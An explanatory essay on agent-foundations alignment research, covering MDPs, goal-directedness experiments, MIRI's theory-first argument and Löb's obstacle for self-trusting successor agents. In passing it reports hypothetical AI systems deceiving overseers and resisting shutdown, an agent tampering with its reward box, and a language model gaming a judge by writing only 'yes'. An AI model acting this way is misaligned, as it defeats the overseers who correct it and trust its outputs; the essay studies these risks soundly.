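# Proved theorems as milestones in agent-theoretic alignment research

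## Agents, theorems and milestones: the background

Agent-theoretic alignment research is a branch of AI safety in which researchers look for mathematical results about idealised agents that they hope will help make advanced AI safe. Many of them call it agent foundations. Most people in AI safety run experiments on existing models, whereas this group mostly writes definitions and proves theorems. The field is small. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey whose compilers say they spent only about two hours on each entry, lists ten papers under agent foundations in its *Theory* section, along with six under the learning-theoretic agenda and four under "tiling agents", which concerns AI systems that modify themselves.

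Researchers in this field sometimes cite a theorem as a milestone, an intermediate result that counts as evidence of a research programme's progress toward its final goal. Critics often accept the proof but question its relevance to the AI systems that companies build. To follow that argument, a reader needs to know what "agent" means in the mathematics and how closely a neural network resembles one.

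### What alignment is after

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes models, quotes this as a statement of the alignment problem. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe the problem as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests. They worry most about artificial general intelligence, AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Such a system with the wrong goal might deceive its overseers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

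Wiener's phrase presupposes that someone can put a purpose into a machine. This is easy for mathematical agents, because the mathematician writes the purpose down, but it is a large part of the difficulty with neural networks.

### The agent on paper

In its simplest mathematical form, an agent is a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. Chess programs and thermostats both have policies. Judging a policy requires a model of the world it acts in, and the standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward function, which assigns a number to states or actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

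Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, use about as simple an example as one could want. The world is a square grid, the states are its cells, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. One cell is the goal. Suppose that entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns nothing. If only the undiscounted total mattered, an agent could wander about for as long as it liked before going in, so modellers usually shrink each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay. The agent then tries to make this sum large:

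r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a cell next to the goal is worth 1, a cell two steps away 0.9, three steps away 0.81, and five steps away about 0.66. These figures are the values of the cells, the most that an agent starting there can expect to collect. They satisfy a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

V(state) = the maximum, over actions, of [expected reward now + γ × expected V(next state)]

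An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in expected total reward. In the grid, it always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value. A computer can find an optimal policy for any MDP small enough to write out in full.

Decision theorists instead center their account of agents on a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that describes what an agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without carrying one has 10. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker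 should take it.

If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the advice changes to leaving it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order. Contemporary decision theorists mostly treat utility as only a measure of preference. On that view, attributing a utility function to an agent describes a pattern in its preferences, and the agent may have no such numbers stored inside it.

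The vocabularies of reward and utility can both describe a Markov decision process (MDP). If the utility of a whole course of events is its discounted sum of rewards, then an optimal policy is exactly one that maximises expected utility. Researchers in this field routinely switch between the two vocabularies, which causes no problems in the mathematics.

### The network that training produces

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers that turn inputs into outputs. In the training process that Ngo and colleagues assume, developers first adjust those numbers until the network predicts text well. They then apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward from a model of human judgement. The finished network does something in every situation, so it has a policy, called the trained policy. Nobody wrote this policy down, and the training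 process doesn't guarantee that it is optimal for the reward function the developers chose.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the question of whether such a network wants reward is confused. He writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it alters the network during training. He concludes that trained agents will not come to value the reward signal itself above other things, and that one should not think of reward as a kind of utility function. One reply is that a process that does no planning can still produce a planner, as evolution produced people who want to win at Go and think many moves ahead to do it. This reply counts against a strong reading of Turner, on which a trained network could never pursue reward, but not against the weaker point that knowing the reward function is not enough to know what the network will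 pursue.

An experiment by Langosco and others, which Ngo and colleagues retell, illustrates the weaker point. Agents earned reward for opening boxes, and each box took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they could no longer use. Seeking keys and seeking opened boxes had led to much the same behaviour in training, and the agents had wrongly learned to seek keys.

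Arghal and colleagues found something similar in a language model. They placed GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, in their grid and compared its moves with an optimal route. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. It also strayed further from the optimal policy in larger and more cluttered grids. One small model on a toy task cannot represent the strongest systems, but the experiment clearly shows how a trained policy can differ from an optimal one and how to measure the difference.

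Some of that gap is plain lack of skill. To separate skill from the use of it, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as a ratio:

(actual return − return of random play) ÷ (best return possible at that skill level − return of random play)

A score of 1 means that the model performs as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The tasks involved building towers from at most five blocks, in some cases with only noisy measurements of each block's height. Most of the models, which date from spring 2025 or earlier, scored below 1. Most could estimate a block's height reasonably well as a separate task but did much worse when it was one step in a larger task. The two best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored so close to 1 that the researchers would not say for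 certain that they fell short.

Whether more capable models behave more like the theoretical agent is in dispute. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into bias, where a model goes wrong the same way each time, and variance, where it goes wrong differently from run to run. A competent optimiser with a mistaken goal should show mostly bias. Across science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by contrast, fitted utilities to language models' preferences and found that larger models came closer to satisfying expected utility theory, which requires a lottery's utility to equal the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The two studies measured different things, and a model could have orderly preferences among described outcomes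 but still make erratic mistakes when carrying out tasks. Newer models have also since replaced those used in both studies.

### What a theorem delivers

A theorem states that if certain assumptions hold, then a certain conclusion follows. A correct proof establishes this permanently, but it doesn't show whether the assumptions hold for a particular machine. Someone has to examine the machine to find that out.

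MDPs provide an example. Mathematicians have proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions, and a discount factor below 1, has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Now suppose a robot is in a building with two junctions that look identical, where the way out is left at one and right at the other. A fixed rule that uses only the camera image must turn the same way at both, so it fails at one of them, and the robot needs a memory. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because "state" there means everything relevant about the situation, and the camera image contains less than that.

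The theorems in this field come in five recurring kinds.

- Existence results: an object with a stated list of properties exists, often because the proof builds one. Turing's proof that a single machine can carry out any computation that another machine can is the classic case.
- Impossibility theorems: no object can meet a stated list of conditions together, so a designer has to give up at least one of them.
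- Tendency results: for most goals in some collection, the best behaviour has a feature in common, such as keeping options open. A great deal depends on how the prover measures "most".
- Performance bounds: an agent of a certain kind cannot do worse than a stated amount. The usual measure is regret, the reward an agent loses by not having followed the best policy from the start.
- Results on what any capable agent must be like: whatever does well enough over a wide range of tasks must have a certain property, for instance an internal model of its surroundings.

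Even a guarantee that sounds practical can depend on a condition that is hard to meet. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that when a system learns a reward function from data and then optimises it, a sufficiently low error in the learned function guarantees low regret in the worst case. They also point out that a learned reward function with low error on its data can still lead to a policy with large regret, mainly because optimisation carries the policy into situations unlike those in the data. An engineer therefore cannot tell from a small test error alone whether the guarantee applies.

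### Why researchers want milestones, and why proofs appeal

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, explains why his field does not run experiments. It studies something that has not happened yet. Powerful agents do not exist, building one in order to test it would be too dangerous, and in his view current models do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a milder version of the same reason: nobody has built generally capable systems, so nobody can simulate them, and theory can help in the meantime. (The full case for putting theory before engineering has a longer history.)

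This kind of work may go on for years before it yields a design, and until then researchers and their funders need some sign of whether it is making progress. The *Shallow review*, in a passage quoted in the 2026 forum discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, describes the intended route as understanding agents rigorously, finding impossibility results and necessary conditions for aligned systems, and eventually using that understanding to design safe architectures. A proved theorem is a natural intermediate result on this route. Other mathematicians can check it, even if they think the programme is misguided. It also has a date and can be published in a journal or at a conference.

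Those same virtues make theorems easy to count, which is a reason for some suspicion. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems, proofs and refutations "the countable part of mathematics" and holds that the real product is human understanding. Recent AI results have strengthened his argument. In July 2026, Jiang, Bertozzi and colleagues (2026) wrote in *From Solvers to Research* that AI provers had achieved remarkable success on well-defined problems but were still limited at discovering theorems or settling open conjectures. By August, Collas was describing language models that refute long-standing conjectures and solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars.

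As proofs become easier to produce, a proof alone becomes weaker evidence that a research programme is advancing, and more depends on the choice of definitions and assumptions. In the same forum discussion, a theorist reported that the models remained "almost always useless" for anything novel, and a later comment about the newest models described the question as still open.

### Two questions for every theorem

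To judge whether a theorem deserves to count as a milestone, we need to know if its assumptions fit real systems and if its conclusion supplies something needed to make AI safe.

How well a model fits its subject is a matter of degree and depends on the model's purpose. *How theory can help AI safety*, an essay by researchers in agent foundations, gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, which can model a body as a point with a mass, a rigid object with a shape, or a structure that flexes under load. A point is a poor likeness of a planet but is often good enough for calculating its orbit. The essay also describes how the theorems of chaos theory, combined with observations of what kind of system the weather is, ruled out forecasts a month ahead.

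A long critical reply to Altair's essay argues that mathematical rigour is worth nothing until someone has shown that the model is useful for the problem at hand, and that humans and today's AI models are available to test this. Altair draws a comparison with the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out without experiments. The critic answers that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a tidy definition, and that many other ideas have resisted one. Neither can show in advance whether agency has a tidy definition, and much of the disagreement about the field is over that question.

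*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, a 2023 forum post, makes the opposite complaint, that the field has failed to progress because it assumes very little about how future AI systems work inside. Richer assumptions would allow stronger and more detailed conclusions, but the theorems would cover fewer systems, and perhaps no real ones.

Answering the second question takes some idea of what safety requires. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) is one list of problems to solve. Two of its entries are that human values are complex and hard to specify, and that an agent with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification. The list is presented as one particular view of the field, so a theorem that helps with none of its entries may still be useful to someone with a different view. Still, checking a theorem against the list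 requires a researcher to name the problem that the theorem is for.

*How theory can help AI safety* gives an example of a conclusion that would matter a great deal, namely how good or bad the future is likely to be if an AI system roughly maximises a utility function that matches human values imperfectly. Many researchers' beliefs about AI risk rest on some answer to this question, but the essay acknowledges that no theorem yet supports any answer.

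## The argument that theory must come before engineering

Much of the mathematics in the following sections comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, or from people who have worked with it. MIRI's leaders held that a theory of idealised agents has to exist before anyone can build powerful AI safely. If they were right, a theorem can count as progress even when no existing machine meets its assumptions.

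Muehlhauser (2013), then MIRI's director, described the general pattern in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, using causality as his example. For centuries philosophers disputed whether anyone could learn what causes what without running an experiment. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that this is sometimes possible, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from observations in seconds. Muehlhauser expected safe AI to follow the same path, but thought that only small pieces of the problem had been turned into mathematics by then.

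He thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out, so the earlier step worried him more. His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that some sophisticated thinkers had called a perfect theory of learning from experience. He thought it fell short for subtle reasons. The same concern applies to every theorem in the field, since each one starts from somebody's translation of a vague idea into a definition.

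### The premises

Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser, wrote a much fuller version two years later. The argument in Soares's *MIRI's Approach* (2015) runs roughly like this:

- With a machine much smarter than its builders, testing is essential but not enough, because people need high confidence in its safety before they first let it loose.
- The builders therefore need to understand why the machine will reach its goals only in acceptable ways.
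- People who could not write a program for a task even with unlimited computing power do not yet understand the task.
- Nobody could write a program that reliably pursues even a very simple goal in the physical world, however fast the computer.
- Mathematicians have a good record of working out foundations decades before anyone can use them.

Soares concludes that researchers should look for problems that would remain unsolved even if the whole challenge were far easier. Of these, he selects the ones that mathematicians can work on today, that ordinary AI research will neglect, and that humans must solve before they can safely hand work over to machines. He also claims that solutions found this way will make AI safer whatever its design turns out to be, which he admits is controversial.

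To show the limits of testing, he describes a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best designs and varies them, to produce an oscillating circuit. One resulting design had no capacitors, which human engineers regard as essential. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If Bird and Layzell had tested their designs on a simulated board without radio waves, they would never have noticed that this could happen. The example is a good argument against simulated tests but a weaker one against testing in general, since they discovered the behavior by running the real circuit.

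### Unlimited computing power

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a famous chess-playing automaton, must be a hoax. He was right, but part of his reasoning was that a machine's steps follow from one another by necessity, while no chess move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon published what amounts to a refutation, an account of how a computer could play perfectly. Give a position the value −1 if the player to move has been checkmated and 0 if the game is drawn. Every other position then gets its value from the positions that can follow it:

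V(position) = the maximum, over legal moves, of −V(position after the move)

The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is bad for the other. A program that worked backwards from the end of every possible game would never make a mistake. Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ lines of play to examine, which put the method far beyond any real computer.

Soares counts 46 years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that took a game from the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in a match in 1997. Deep Blue searched the same branching tree of moves, but to a limited depth and with estimated values instead of exact ones. Soares argues that someone with Poe's understanding of chess was not ready to write a practical program, because he lacked the idea of the tree.

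Soares thinks that AI safety is still at the stage computer chess was at in Poe's time, when nobody knew how to write a chess program even in principle. He asks the reader to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and some robotic factories, with the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" just means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Nobody knows what program would make the computer pursue that goal.

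A brute-force recipe does exist for a different sort of task, in which a box outputs a score. It is roughly the idea behind AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The machine treats every computer program, up to some length, as a guess about what is producing its observations. It discards the guesses that its observations contradict and gives shorter programs more weight, typically 2 to the power of minus the length in bits, so a 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth. Then it picks the actions that the remaining guesses predict will score highest. This recipe requires that the machine cannot tamper with the box. If it can, its best plan is probably to make the box print the top score forever.

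A machine meant to make diamonds has no ready-made measure of how much diamond exists. It would have to count the carbon atoms in each of its hypotheses about the world, but each hypothesis is an opaque program with nothing in it labelled "carbon atom". Even if a programmer found the right place to attach the label, the label would have to stay attached when the machine learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. A human could press a reward button whenever the machine seemed to be making diamonds, but Soares doubts that this will always work when the machine is much more intelligent than the human.

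Two readers objected to this whole approach. Jacob Cannell, a critic with an engineer's view of machine learning, thought that unlimited computing power might make the problem harder to think about, because a machine that predicts the far future in full detail would have a model so complex that specifying a goal over it becomes nearly impossible. Children manage by starting with a small model of the world and small goals and enlarging both together. Kaj Sotala argued that the diamond puzzle may be an artefact of AIXI, which assumes one true model of the world. Real systems have limited resources and switch between rough and detailed models as needed, so carbon never disappears from the only model they have. Their models must still agree on what carbon is, but Sotala expected ordinary AI researchers to solve that anyway, because no general intelligence would work without it.

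Soares replied that a designer with too much computing power can leave some of it unused, and that he was not after exact solutions. He expected any good answer to involve a lot of statistics. This answers Cannell better than Sotala, who was asking whether the idealisation leads researchers to work on the wrong problem. Chess doesn't help to settle Sotala's question, because its rules fully specify the goal in advance, while the diamond problem is hard mostly because nothing specifies the goal.

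### Rockets

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the same case in 2018 in a dialogue set in a world that has rockets but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. A researcher there can't say which way to point a rocket so that it reaches the Moon, even ignoring wind and weather. She therefore studies an easier question, how fast a cannonball must be fired to circle the Earth and return to its starting point. Her visitor finds this absurd, since nobody plans to go to the Moon by cannonball. An earlier MIRI essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, had already used the rocket comparison. It likens MIRI's work to plotting a course to the landing site, and treats getting the rocket safely up to speed and choosing the site as separate tasks.

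The dialogue defends idealisation well, but Newton could check his theory against the Moon and the planets, whose positions astronomers had spent lifetimes recording. A theorist of superintelligent agents has no such observations. The dialogue explains why it can be sensible to study a simplified problem, such as the cannonball, but leaves open how a theorist would find out that she had chosen the wrong one.

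### The historical record

Soares cites Alan Turing, Alonzo Church, Andrey Kolmogorov and Shannon as people who formalised a subject before the machines existed. In other cases, the machines came first.

| Field | Theory | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Church and Turing define computability, 1936 | Programmable computers, 1940s |
| Spaceflight | Newton's laws, 1687 | First satellite, 1957 |
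| Chess | Shannon's perfect player, 1950 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 |
| Communication | Shannon's information theory, 1948 | Telegraph, 1840s; telephone, 1876 |
| Steam power | Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824 | Newcomen's engine, 1712 |
| Aeroplanes | Kutta and Joukowski on lift, 1902–1906 | The Wright brothers' flight, 1903 |
| Deep learning | No general theory yet | Breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 |

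Computation, which Altair also cites, is the best example of theory coming first, since Turing was answering a question in logic. But Konrad Zuse finished a programmable machine in 1941, apparently without having read Turing, so the theory was not strictly necessary for the first machines. Quantum computing also looks like a case of theory coming first, as theorists had worked out much of what such computers could do before anyone had a useful one.

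Information theory came a century after the telegraph, but it went on to guide what engineers built. Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity. Below it, some code makes errors as rare as one likes, and above it no code does. If a line flips each bit with probability p, the capacity is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With 11% of bits flipped, the channel capacity C is almost exactly one half, so at best about half the bits sent can carry the message. Shannon's proof didn't supply a practical code, and engineers first came close to the limit 45 years later, with turbo codes in 1993.

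The steam engine is the standard counterexample to the claim that theory must come before engineering. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines more than a century before Sadi Carnot, prompted by existing engines, asked how much work heat can yield. In its modern form, his result is that no engine can turn more than 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, the limit is about 21%. The theory was still useful to later engineers such as Rudolf Diesel, who started from it when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

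A defender of MIRI can answer that people could recover from their mistakes with steam engines. Boilers blew up for decades, and an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people in 1865, but nobody feared that one bad boiler would end humanity. I think this is the strongest part of the theory-first case, and it doesn't depend on the historical analogies. But it supports putting theory first less than it seems to, because better steel, inspections and published codes did more to make boilers safe than Carnot's theorem did.

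Critics of MIRI have also cited the Wright brothers. In 1901 the brothers began to doubt the published figures on lift, so they built a wind tunnel and tested more than two hundred wing shapes. By the end of 1902 they had made over a thousand glides, and they solved the problem of steering on gliders that already flew well. On this account, they learned to control aircraft through the same work that improved flight, and a separate institute for the theory of steering would have had little to study.

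Some of MIRI's own examples fit the argument less neatly on closer inspection. Kolmogorov gave probability firm foundations in 1933, but insurers had been selling life policies based on mortality tables since the 1760s. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay pointed out that the biologist Sewall Wright had formalised the simplest case of causal inference before Pearl, while studying heredity in the 1920s. Soares held that Pearl's mathematics had replaced the tangled hand-written rules of 1970s expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning. Cannell instead remembered those rules surviving for decades in robotics, speech recognition and computer vision, until they were replaced by neural networks, which had very little theory behind them.

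These lists also include only theories that worked. In the early decades of AI, researchers put theory first when they tried to build intelligence on formal logic, but learning from data worked better. Without a count of such failures, the lists show that theory can come first but give little evidence of how often this approach succeeds.

### Is rationality like momentum or like fitness?

The question underlying the analogies is whether there is a simple theory to find. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. Ngo contrasted momentum, which has an exact equation and which physicists can prove things about, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but nobody can write a simple formula for it, because the formula would have to describe an organism's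 whole body, its genes and its surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to resemble momentum. Ngo doubted this, mainly because human brains and neural networks, the nearest thing to brains that anyone has built, are both messy.

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, thought Ngo had misidentified the disagreement. He considered rationality closer to fitness himself, but pointed out that biologists still need the theory of evolution. The theory explains why animals have so much in common, even though it can't be used to compute a particular animal's fitness.

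A sceptic in the same exchange then asked how an imprecise theory could be applied to a real AI system. Programmers can stack one layer of software on another because each layer behaves almost exactly as specified. In his view, an imprecise theory supports conclusions one step away from it and not much further, while MIRI needed at least two steps, from the theory to machine learning and from there to a finished system. Demski replied that safety arguments needn't predict everything. In computer security, a good argument rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. The sceptic answered that those assumptions still have to be about the system people actually build. Neither changed the other's mind much, but the exchange probably comes closer to the central disagreement than the comparison with momentum does.

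Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme has its own section below, defended a view closer to realism. She wrote that nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, but one can expect a fairly simple account of which shapes continents can take. In her analogy, a human brain is like Africa, one particular and rather arbitrary case, and a theory of intelligence would cover the whole range of possible minds. Her model for such a theory is computational complexity theory, which seldom gives a programmer the best algorithm but does show what kind of guarantee is possible.

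One objection was that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they improve. The schoolbook way of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. Faster methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4 but are much harder to describe. Kosoy replied that mathematicians may one day find a best method, or may prove that the improvements go on forever with ever longer descriptions, and that either result would count as understanding the problem. This is a fair answer about what can be understood, but it is less reassuring for an engineer, who could end up with a proof that the strongest minds have no short description.

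Ngo later narrowed his claim to a doubt that intelligence stays well defined when extrapolated to perfection, much as "perfect fitness" has no particular meaning. He has since said that he changed his mind dramatically and now holds something close to the view he once criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he calls the principles of agency "scale-free", meaning that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. This is a kind of realism, though it requires theorists to study firms and governments as well as idealised agents.

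### Puzzles and neural networks

A blunter complaint is that the theorists worked on what they enjoyed. Doubts about MIRI's choices go back at least to October 2013. Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, opened Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* that month by admitting that he and two colleagues often thought MIRI's strategy was bad. Daniel Dewey later assessed the work at length for the same funder. In 2021 an alignment researcher wrote angrily that MIRI's people had followed their favourite puzzles, stuck to one framing while deep learning advanced, and then declared everyone else's work hopeless. He was tired of explaining to anxious newcomers that they did not need to master decision theory. He later apologised for the tone and for being uncharitable, but he still thought the underlying issues mattered.

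Ngo, who says he was not a realist in 2018, defended Yudkowsky's position with an analogy. If a man wants to cure ageing, and many people join him but develop better and better treatments for cancer, he may be right that they are leaving the main problem alone, even if the treatments are excellent. The analogy is fair to Yudkowsky's position, but it assumes that alignment has a core that work on current networks cannot address, which is what the critic wanted somebody to demonstrate.

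In 2023 Soares gave a reason to put theory before engineering. He argued that AI was once an attempt to understand how minds work, but that this attempt failed, and engineers now train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data without understanding the result. He expected a mind grown this way to care about odd correlates of its training signal, much as the agents in Langosco's experiment kept collecting keys.

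One critic answered with an episode from his own work. He had trained a language model to write text that a second model, acting as judge, would approve by answering "yes". The judge was more likely to answer "yes" if the word already appeared in the text. The trained model's text became more agreeable, then its sentences began with "yes", and finally it wrote nothing else. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, did not stop this, because the original model also gives a high probability to a long run of yeses continuing. He found several remedies, including averaging the trained model's weights with the original's and, better, scoring the steps towards a goal as well as the goal.

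He took this as evidence that engineers can find and fix such failures without a theory of minds. He also conceded that training a misaligned system and repairing it afterwards would not do for a superintelligent one. The story supports both sides, because ordinary experiment solved the problem but he had not foreseen it, as with the circuit that became a radio.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

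Altair wrote in 2025 that agent foundations uses the tools of mathematics to study something that is supposed to be real, so it is neither typical science nor typical mathematics. In his account, scientists look for the simplest theory that matches observations and then test its predictions, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. A critic compared the field to string theory, which also works at extremes where nobody can run a test. Altair replied that he wants a general theory of agency with testable predictions about present and near-future systems, and the critic said he would like to see some of those predictions.

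Others still share Altair's aim. In *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a reader praises the mission of Altair's research group, Dovetail, and hopes for a deep mathematical understanding of AI in place of "merely following empirical gradients". Researchers also continue to publish new theory. The forum's *Agent foundations* topic page lists an April 2026 paper by Kosoy on predicting sequences.

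Time has become the harder difficulty. In the two cases where Shannon supplied the theory, practice took about 45 years to approach the ideal he described. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, a theory begun now will not have that long. Muehlhauser had already described this problem in 2013 with Nick Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline". Some theorists now draw a practical conclusion from the lack of time. One writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI down than by joining him, and that he stays because theory is what he is good at.

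AI systems that do research might shorten the wait, but Soares's filters apply here. He wanted humans to solve the problems they could not safely delegate, since it is difficult to trust an unreliable reasoner to design reliable reasoning. This is much less of a worry for proofs, because a simple program can check a formal proof no matter who or what wrote it. The worry remains for definitions, because no program can check whether a definition of "agent" or "goal" has left out something important.

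## Reflective stability: can an agent trust the successor it builds?

If AI systems come to design better AI systems, a safety property of the first one is worth little unless the next one keeps it. An agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its present goals and way of making decisions when able to rewrite itself or build a successor. Many agents are not, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows why with a thought experiment.

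A being that can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Before the flip, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. An agent that would refuse on heads will therefore want to turn itself into one that pays if it knows the game is coming.

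MIRI's researchers started with a simpler agent that uses no probabilities and acts only on proofs. It has trouble trusting successors even when they share its goal exactly.

### Löb's theorem and the agent that acts on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property "tiles" if each agent passes it on to its successor, as a floor pattern repeats. Their agent reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action achieves its goal. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule but has more computing power.

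The successor will meet situations that the builder cannot foresee, so the builder has to approve it without knowing what it will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on how hard it is to write characters cleverer than oneself. The builder can reason as follows:

1. The successor's program shows that it does an action b only if T proves that b achieves the goal.
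2. If T proves that b achieves the goal, then b does achieve the goal.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.

The middle step looks harmless, since the builder relies on T's proofs every time it acts. But the builder has to prove that step inside T, for every possible b, and in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that this is impossible. His theorem, in the form that *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) gives, holds for any sentence φ:

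If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. The argument uses a self-referential sentence S, "if T proves S, then φ", which can be constructed by Gödel's methods. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".

- Suppose there is a proof of S in T. T can check that proof, so it also proves that T proves S. Put together with S, this yields φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
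- By the assumption, T can go from "T proves φ" to φ. It therefore proves "if T proves S, then φ".
- That sentence is S, so T has proved S.
- T can check the proof it now has, so it proves that T proves S, and φ follows.

Take φ to be something false, such as 0 = 1. A theory that trusted all its own proofs would prove that 0 = 1, and could then prove anything. The builder can therefore justify the middle step only for actions it has already shown to be good. It could approve only a successor whose every move it had worked out in advance, and there would be little point in building one. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle.

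The builder can prove that its successor takes no action without a proof of its safety and builds only successors that follow the same rule, but it cannot prove that the successor's proofs are correct. One reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a gentler introduction to the paper, suggested that the first proof should be enough. The builder could adopt a special rule that exempts successors from the proof requirement, but then its approval of them would no longer rest on a proof that the goal will be reached.

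Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose two programs play, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Both cooperate, though one might expect their searches to fail. One can prove from their source code that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, they will both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof does exist. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, counts Andrew Critch's extension of this idea to realistic, non-identical agents among MIRI's most interesting findings.

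### Ways round the obstacle, and what they cost

The simplest workaround is a chain of ever weaker theories. T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one that reasons in T₃. After five generations, the agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve a successor that does the same. Each successor also accepts fewer proofs than its builder did.

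One of the reviewers Soares was answering thought this was good enough, since the designer could start the chain at any finite height. Soares replied that MIRI's researchers regarded the failure of self-trust as a symptom, and that they wanted to find out what was wrong with their models of reasoning rather than just pick a big number. His answer makes sense for a research strategy, but it concedes that an engineer who had to build such agents could easily avoid the problem.

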